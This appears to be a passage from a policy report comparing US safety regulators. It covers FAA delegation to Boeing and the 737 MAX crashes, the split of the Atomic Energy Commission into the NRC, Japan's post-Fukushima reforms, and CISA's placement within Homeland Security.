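| Top priority | None stated in the FAA's list | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Regulating air commerce | To best promote "its development and safety" | To best promote safety |
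| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" | "encouraging and developing", now "including new aviation technology" |
| The administrator's general duty | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and "safety of air commerce" |

The House had wanted to remove the promotional language from the general duty as well. The Senate wanted to keep it and add safety, and the negotiators took the Senate's version of that clause. The administrator still "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics" under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

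The negotiators also did not expect the FAA to behave differently. In their joint statement, they said they intended no change to its organisation or functions, and that the provision was there to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress told the agency to choose the least costly or burdensome rules that would provide comparable safety at small commuter airports. It also ordered a review of older regulations that cost governments or businesses $25 million or more a year.

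Congress made a real change in 1996 when it made safety the FAA's top priority, but the agency kept its duty to encourage flying. This complicates comparisons of the FAA before and after 1996, because later failures may stem partly from that remaining duty and not only from a culture left over from the dual mandate.

### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

The 1958 act also had a section on the "delegation of powers and duties to private persons". Under delegation, a regulated company's own staff carry out checks for the regulator. The FAA has relied on it for more than half a century, and other countries' aviation authorities use it too. For a new airliner, it works roughly as follows.

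1. The manufacturer submits certification plans that set out how it will show that the design meets each safety requirement.
2. The FAA decides which items to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate. It is supposed to keep whatever is new or critical to safety.
3. For a delegated item, authorised representatives, who are the manufacturer's employees, examine the tests and analyses and decide whether the design complies.
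4. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the riskier items, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can also let the manufacturer issue.

The FAA used to appoint these representatives one by one, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which took about four years to bring in fully. Under it, the FAA authorises a company, which can then appoint and manage the representatives itself if it is experienced. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing managers and advisers came to stand between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this partly because its specialists were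 getting too many enquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check had gone.

By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of American and foreign regulators that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw them. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, so there were about 60 representatives for each engineer. The Transportation Department's Inspector General counted 42 staff, 23 of them engineers, who had to do certification work as well as oversight.

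The FAA also delegated more certification work to Boeing as the project went on. The Inspector General found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%.

### What the 737 MAX investigations found

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled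 it back up.

MCAS, automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. It activated four times in about six minutes on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. Most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed before the first crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and its language is often accusatory, but much of it rests on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents. These show that at several points people at Boeing knew something about MCAS that the FAA's engineers needed to know.

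In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. In 2015 a representative asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised the danger of repeated activation. Both faults later brought the aircraft down. The 2016 concerns did not reach the FAA, and Boeing did not resolve them.

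In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

The committee acknowledged that not all of this silence broke the rules. Boeing was not required to pass on the simulator result, for example, and a representative who read the job narrowly could conclude that it covered only compliance. Pressure may also have kept representatives quiet. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

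The FAA made its own mistakes. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it first kept responsibility for safety documents related to the MCAS software with its own engineers, then delegated it to Boeing. Its offices also communicated poorly with each other. The review concluded that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls.

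In other cases the specialists knew about the problem, but their managers overruled them. The committee names two such cases, one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables and one about lightning protection on Boeing's 787. The FAA also excused the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots rank several warnings at once, after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. Both crews faced a confusing mass of warnings, so the system might have helped them.

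### Promotional habits or borrowed knowledge

Many people concluded that the FAA kept promoting the industry after Congress told it to put safety first. Another explanation is that the FAA depended so heavily on Boeing's staff and knowledge that it could not have supervised them properly, whatever its attitude. What the FAA knew at each point helps decide between these explanations, because it could not have chosen to overlook a fault it didn't know about.

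The FAA's dependence on Boeing explains more about the original approval of MCAS than the duty to promote aviation does. The officials who should have stopped the design did not understand it; only people working for Boeing did. Delegation also tends to erode the expertise an agency needs to delegate safely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that the FAA's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved in the work. The FAA had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new, so they were unlikely to gain that insight later.

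Dependence does not explain the FAA's decisions on the rudder cables or the lightning protection, where its own experts had reached a view, or its response to the Lion Air crash, by which time it knew about MCAS. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. That analysis became public at a House hearing a year later. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX later than China, the European Union and Canada did.

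A survey of the FAA's safety staff, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation ran for the agency in 2019 and 2020, provides similar evidence. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. But respondents were selective in their criticism. Many said senior leaders worried too much about what the industry wanted, while 71% thought their immediate manager supported safety.

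An agency can face this kind of pressure without a legal duty to promote its industry. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry to improve certification, which led, among other things, to more delegation. Airlines and manufacturers also complained when certificates were late, while the benefits of careful review were hard to measure, like those Biber describes. In 2015 the Inspector General found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often caught minor faults, such as paperwork errors, instead of serious risks.

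The decision to raise Boeing's share of the tasks from a third to nearly nine-tenths connects the two explanations. FAA managers who wanted to keep to the manufacturer's schedule had a reason to delegate more, and each delegation left their own engineers knowing less. On this evidence, the FAA's safety work depended heavily on how many experienced engineers it had and whether their managers would back them, and the 1996 change in wording made little difference in either direction.

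### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation start with the safety record. According to an FAA fact sheet that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year.

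The record is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence for the form of delegation that Boeing used, because regulators had approved most of the designs in service in those years before the 2005 programme was fully in place. The figures also exclude foreign airlines, and therefore both MAX crashes, and they reflect the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as certifiers. The run of safe years ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but that accident had nothing to do with how the FAA certifies designs.

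The other argument is cost. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that doing all the certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That would more than double the agency's safety staff. Many of the recruits would have to come from the manufacturers, since few other people know how a particular flight-control system works, and their knowledge would start to go out of date once they left. Elwell was defending his own programme and had no reason to choose a low estimate, but even 5,000 people would be hard to hire.

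A regulator can delegate some work without delegating nearly all of it, though. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas and did not propose abolishing the delegation system. At the outset, the FAA let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans itself, and the review observed that letting a manufacturer do this did not seem to be common practice at the agency.

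### The 2020 law and delegation since

Congress took a similar middle course in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA once again approves the individual representatives, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a new and critical feature. Each provision addresses something that went wrong with MCAS, and most concern information and staff rather than the agency's mission.

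The law also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements. There were reasonable arguments for giving pilots the same cockpit across all versions, but Congress was making the same concession to Boeing that the FAA had made before the crashes.

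In February 2024, an expert review that Congress had requested found that Boeing had made retaliation against representatives harder by reorganising its certification unit, but that managers could still affect the representatives' pay and furlough ranking. The month before, a panel had blown out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it.

The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. It had stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, and from late September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This lets the agency compare its findings directly with Boeing's and keeps its inspectors in practice. However, the arrangement covers checks on individual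 aircraft leaving the factory, not checks on their design, where the MCAS error was.

### An investigator that cannot regulate

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and attached it to the new Transportation Department, which also took in the FAA. The Congress that split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 also decided that accident investigators should be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, since investigators might have to criticise those agencies. The board left the department in 1975.

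The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, determines the probable cause and publishes its reports and recommendations. It cannot issue a rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days, but may refuse them. By the board's own count, agencies, companies and other recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five of the more than 15,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967.

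That is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone, but it somewhat overstates the board's influence. It gives an easy change to a checklist the same weight as an expensive refit of the fleet, and it counts a recommendation as a success however long it took. The recommendation on cargo fires was carried out only after ten years and a crash. In 2014, after a battery fire on a 787, the board also criticised the FAA's certification of the aircraft for failing to identify a design flaw. The FAA kept delegating more of the MAX's certification to Boeing for two years after that.

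The NTSB also relies on the industry's knowledge. It has only about 400 staff, so it invites manufacturers and airlines to join its investigations as "parties" and help establish the facts. RAND researchers who reviewed the board in 1999 warned that this could create conflicts of interest, because the parties may later be defendants in court. But the board excludes the parties when it analyses the evidence and decides the cause. Under the FAA's system, Boeing's employees both supplied the facts about most of the MAX and decided whether it complied.

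The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't approve anything, so it has no earlier approval to defend when an aircraft crashes. But it usually begins its work after people have died, and it depends on a regulator to act on what it learns. The FAA was free to reject the board's 1988 recommendation on cargo holds, but it had to give its reasons in writing, and after the ValuJet crash the board could compare those reasons with what had happened.

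## What did splitting the Atomic Energy Commission achieve?

In 1974, Congress made accident investigators independent and also broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which for two decades had developed reactors, encouraged companies to buy them and decided whether they were safe. Congress put the promotion and regulation of nuclear power in separate agencies, each with its own leaders and budget, whereas it later rewrote the FAA's duties without reorganising the agency.

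### How one commission came to do both

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of nearly everything nuclear in the United States. Weapons were their main business, and private companies could not build reactors. Congress changed the law in 1954, mostly for prestige. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). The 1954 act let companies own reactors. It told the AEC to encourage the industry and to protect the public from radiation, and left it in charge of weapons.

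The commissioners took safety seriously, partly because they knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry. But companies hesitated to invest, and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC kept threatening to make the government build reactors itself. Walker and Wellock, who were staff historians at the agency that now regulates reactors, conclude that AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be resolved than that anyone would build reactors. Biber's theory would predict this, since a new reactor is much more visible than an unresolved safety question.

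In 1956, for example, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which can make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a House committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, then voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit. One of the three explained that waiting for proper assurance might delay a very important programme. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

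After this dispute, the oversight committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the expert panel a statutory body in 1957, required its reports on licence applications to be public, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC opposed all three reforms.

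### What the AEC did with its own laboratories' doubts

In the late 1960s utilities ordered so many reactors that the regulators could not keep up. From 1965 to 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Utilities were also ordering much larger reactors, of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest in operation produced about 200.

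Size mattered because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, as the waste products in its fuel decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel. Experts had been confident that the containment building around a small reactor would hold in whatever a melted core released. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the containment of a large reactor might fail. Public safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which is supposed to flood the core with water after a leak, and nobody had tested one at close to full scale.

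In 1964 the AEC had started building a reactor in Idaho to study such accidents. The engineers planned to break a coolant pipe in the winter of 1968, withhold the emergency water and watch the core melt. Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at AEC headquarters, stopped the work when it was about a tenth complete. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), he wanted stricter quality standards and thought it a waste of money to study an accident that well-built equipment would prevent. Construction stopped completely between May 1968 and October 1970. Meanwhile the AEC moved money from this and other safety research to the breeder reactor, over the objections of its regulatory staff and its expert panel.

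The regulators could do little except complain, because they had no research budget. They needed Shaw's division to run the experiments, and its main job was to develop reactors. Shaw had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear navy, and was a zealot for quality control, so he does not seem to have been careless. His training had led him to believe that good engineering made the regulators' questions unnecessary, which is close to what Wilson meant by an agency's culture.

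Researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests in late 1970 and early 1971, using an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water, steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The tests showed that the methods for predicting such accidents were unreliable, but they did not prove that a real system would fail, because the apparatus differed from a real reactor in so many ways.

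These results were awkward for the AEC because utilities wanted faster licensing and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC tried to keep the tests from becoming public and even withheld information about them from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, it published "interim acceptance criteria" that emergency cooling systems had to meet. These were stricter than the old requirements and forced some plants to run at lower power.

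News of the tests got out anyway, and in early 1972 the AEC opened public hearings that it hoped would settle the matter. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, played a leading part, and engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they too had doubts about the criteria. Some laboratory staff were afraid to speak openly. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a reporter for *Science* had to meet scientists at night on a back street in Idaho Falls. Many at the laboratory believed that managers were getting rid of dissenters, although it was also laying people off for other reasons.

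The final rule made small but important changes to the interim criteria, including lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The AEC refused to shut down or reduce the power of twenty operating plants in the meantime, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records. The Idaho reactor ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, ten years late, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted.

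The AEC's optimism about emergency cooling was therefore probably justified, but it had no good way of knowing this when it made its decisions. Between 1963 and 1969 it approved construction of 38 reactors larger than 515 megawatts. A regulator with its own research money could have insisted on the experiment before most of them were built, and the results might also have reassured the public.

### What Congress divided in 1974

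By 1973, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The agency tried a smaller reform before it was split. That year its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw's division to a separate one, and Shaw resigned.

Safety was one reason for the split, and licensing was another. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. Some supporters of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 therefore expected stricter regulation, while others expected quicker approvals. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) explained to President Ford that the bill would abolish the AEC and create a research agency, a regulator and a council on energy policy. Ford signed it that October, and the new agencies opened in January 1975.

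| | Energy Research and Development Administration | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Work taken over from the AEC | Weapons, national laboratories, reactor development | Licensing, safety rules, inspection |
| AEC employees transferred | 6,320 | 1,970 |
| Leadership | One administrator | Five commissioners, at most three from one party |
| What happened next | Became part of the Energy Department in 1977 | Still regulates civilian reactors |

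The act also gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The hearings had shown that regulators struggled to get experiments done, and they might have faced the same problem again because the laboratories had gone to the research agency. Under the act, the NRC would choose the questions and pay for the work, and other federal agencies had to carry it out when asked. Congress did not want the NRC to build a second set of laboratories, or to design reactors and then judge its own designs. The NRC later sponsored the delayed tests in Idaho.

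### Three Mile Island and the staff who moved

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water poured out of the reactor. The instrument readings were confusing, so the operators did not realise the reactor was losing water, and they cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

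President Carter appointed John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Among other things, the commission examined whether the 1974 act had separated regulation from promotion, as Congress intended. It found the NRC so "preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. A serving NRC commissioner had told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission also criticised the NRC for routinely labelling problems that affected several plants "generic", which allowed it to license each plant without solving them.

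Attitudes were unlikely to change much in four years, because most of the NRC's first employees had been the AEC's regulators and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. They brought the AEC's procedures and queue of applications with them. They also still assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose coolant through a break in a large pipe, the subject of the cooling hearings, and gave much less attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

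Not all of this comes from a lingering wish to promote nuclear power. The assumption about large pipes was an ordinary mistake that some of the AEC's fiercest critics shared. The preoccupation with licensing also has a simpler explanation. Utilities and Congress could count licences and complain when they were late, and separating the regulators from the promoters did not change what outsiders could measure.

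The split removed the people who could overrule the regulators. Walker and Wellock argue that the NRC's judgements on safety were less influenced by the priorities of reactor development, and some evidence from before the accident supports this. In 1975 the NRC published a large study, commissioned by the AEC, which concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of hazards such as fires and dam failures. Experts inside and outside the agency objected that the data did not support the study's summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary, which the AEC of 1971 seems very unlikely to have done.

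Most of the changes in practice came after the accident. The NRC suspended new operating licences for almost a year, tightened operator training, put at least two resident inspectors at every plant site and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. The partial meltdown arguably changed the regulators' work more than the reorganisation had, although a combined agency might have resisted some of these reforms.

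The NRC was still susceptible to commercial pressure 27 years after the split relieved regulators of the duty to promote nuclear power. In late 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to save the company money.

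### The complaint that the NRC has no reason to say yes

Other critics think the split made regulation too strict. Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that reorganising a regulator does not change its incentives or align its goals with society's need for cheap, clean and reliable electricity at a tolerable risk. The public will blame officials for approving a reactor that melts down, but not for the higher bills and air pollution deaths that result if they delay a reactor for five years and a coal plant runs in its place. An extra round of questions protects the officials, and the applicant pays for it because the NRC charges by the hour. Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

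The NRC's licensing record looks bad. The White House has pointed out that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners applied for a licence in 2008, got it in 2012 and started the reactors in 2023 and 2024. The project cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million and two million labour hours preparing its first design for NRC review. The technical review took another three and a half years.

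Defenders of the NRC have good replies to some of these criticisms. Licensing had already slowed under the AEC, where the average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. Utilities also stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. That left the NRC with no new applications to approve, but it did grant full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after it resumed licensing in 1980. At Vogtle, the licence took four of the fifteen years between application and operation. Construction problems, including the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, took up most of the rest.

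It is harder to say how much safety rules added to building costs. In a 2020 study of American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervising workers. Regulation could have caused some of that increase, because rules that change halfway through construction require more engineers and supervisors. The NRC may also be partly responsible for the lack of applications, since companies that expect a slow and expensive review may never apply. The most plausible reading is that regulation contributed to the long lull in reactor building but was not its main cause.

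Congress accepted part of the complaint in the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and became law in July 2024. The act cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants and set deadlines for some reviews at existing nuclear sites. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to call for regulation that is efficient and does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. This moved the NRC slightly in the opposite direction from the FAA in 1996, although asking a regulator not to obstruct an industry needlessly is much weaker than asking it to promote one.

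President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also told the commission to cut staff in some areas, overhaul its regulations by November 2026, and reconsider the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm.

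Reviews have since become quicker. In December 2025, the NRC finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. The original schedule was 27 months. The NRC approved construction the following March. The executive order can explain only part of the speedup, because the review was a year old when Trump signed it. Six days after the signing, the NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor following a review of less than two years, so the staff must have been working faster already, although a second design from the same company is also easier to review than the first. The dates don't show whether the reviews missed anything, and it could be decades before anyone finds out.

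The 2025 orders also weakened the separation that Congress made in 1974 between promoting and regulating nuclear power. A companion order directed the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, to authorise some private test reactors without an NRC licence. Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a faster approval route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. If the NRC relies heavily on those tests, an agency that promotes nuclear power will again produce much of the safety evidence.

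### What legal independence is worth now

Congress meant the NRC's commissioners to be hard to remove. They serve staggered five-year terms, and the 1974 framework allowed a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without giving any of these reasons. In September 2025 Bradley Crowell, another Democratic commissioner, told senators that the administration could fire him on any given day.

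Trump had already brought the agency's rule-making under closer White House control. Presidents since Reagan had required ordinary executive agencies to send major rules to the White House for review, but had exempted independent agencies. A February 2025 order ended that exemption and required independent agencies to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law.

The Supreme Court then removed most of the legal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Trump had fired her and a colleague. According to Mayer Brown (2026), he did not assert any of the reasons for dismissal that the law allowed. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC commissioners on the theory that they exercised "no part of the executive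 power".

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will (Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026)). The Court traced the president's power to remove officials back to debates in the First Congress in 1789, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). In a separate, narrow ruling, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case before dismissing her (the National Constitution Center's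 *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

The NRC issues licences, writes binding rules and fines companies, so it would be very hard to argue that it exercises no executive power. Its commissioners have almost certainly lost their protection from removal too. Congress can still create a commission with several members and fixed terms, but it can no longer guarantee that members will serve their full terms if the president wants to remove them.

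How much this loss matters depends on how much protection from dismissal achieved. The NRC's commissioners had full protection in 1979, yet the Kemeny inquiry thought the agency still put licensing ahead of safety. The inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could remove at any time, because it thought nobody was clearly in charge. Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more power. Protection from dismissal would not have produced the missing cooling experiments either, because regulators needed money and a right to commission research for those.

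Parts of the 1974 settlement survive. The NRC still has its own staff, research office and safety mission, its expert panel still publishes its advice, and opponents can still challenge a licence in court. A president who wants to force through a doubtful reactor may have to dismiss commissioners openly, whereas the AEC could quietly shift money between two of its divisions. The more serious danger is that commissioners who know they can be dismissed will approve the reactor without being told to, and nobody outside the NRC will be able to detect it.

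### Japan's regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan kept regulation and promotion together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, set up in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. Officials rotated between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector might next work for the people whose projects he had inspected. When an engineer reported that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had concealed cracks in its reactors, the regulators passed his name to the company. An electricity company later disclosed that the agency had asked it in 2007 to plant friendly questions at a public meeting about nuclear power.

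In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all the plant's electricity, but neither had made sure that anything was done about it.

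The Kurokawa inquiry also provides an unusually direct comparison with the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site, including their normal means of cooling the fuel. Japanese regulators learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the power companies. The Kurokawa commission thought the accident might have been preventable if they had, and if TEPCO had acted on them. The NRC had its own reason to consider terrorism, so the regulators' different places in government do not explain the whole difference. But sharing the information would have taken very little effort, and the Japanese agency's reluctance to do even that suggests it did not want to raise new doubts about its ministry's reactors.

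Japan had a second safety body, outside the ministry, that was supposed to check the first. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and asked the power companies to help write the explanation of why plants didn't need to. Being separate from the ministry was little use while the body depended on the industry for its reasoning.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. Most of its first employees came from the old agency, as at the NRC in 1975. But the Japanese law restricted when staff could return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so employees no longer had to worry about pleasing a future boss there. The authority also wrote new standards in 2013, which existing reactors had to meet before restarting.

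The authority has used these powers. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had returned to service by the end of 2025. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. The owner had applied nine years earlier, so the complaint about slow reviews also applies in Japan. The disaster itself is also a major reason for the stricter approach, because it turned much of the public against nuclear power and made leniency politically dangerous. Even so, Japan's reform changed its officials' career prospects and the rules they applied, while the American split of 1974 left most of the rules and working habits unchanged until a reactor meltdown.

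## How did cybersecurity fare as an agency of its own inside Homeland Security?

Congress made a milder change in cybersecurity than when it rewrote the FAA's duties or broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. In November 2018 it gave the Department of Homeland Security staff who defended computer networks a clearer name, a director and more control over their own administration, but kept them inside the department. They became the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the similarly named AI testing centre CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026.

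CISA has no duty to promote an industry, so it doesn't have a dual mandate. Homeland Security also handles borders, immigration, disasters and airport security, all larger or more contentious than defending networks.

### What happened to the agencies that moved first

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies, with about 170,000 employees, into the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in early 2003. The previous merger of this kind, President Carter's creation of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), was small by comparison (Perrow, 2006, *The Disaster after 9/11*).

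President George W. Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed one bigger than anybody in Congress had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight in Congress and partly because a huge department would serve domestic goals unrelated to terrorism. If a president moves an agency and gives it new security work without enough new money, it has to take money from its older duties, and nobody has to repeal those duties or defend cutting them. Cohen and colleagues think security suffered as well, and see similar attempts to gain control in earlier reorganisations, including Carter's creation of the Energy Department.

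The Coast Guard, which rescues sailors, inspects ships, protects fisheries and responds to oil spills, was one agency with a lot to lose. For this reason, a group of legislators from both parties tried to keep it out of the department. They failed, but they did get some protection into the 2002 act, which required the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions "intact and without significant reduction". According to Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, its regulatory work still came under pressure from shifting budgets, new missions and the reorganisation itself.

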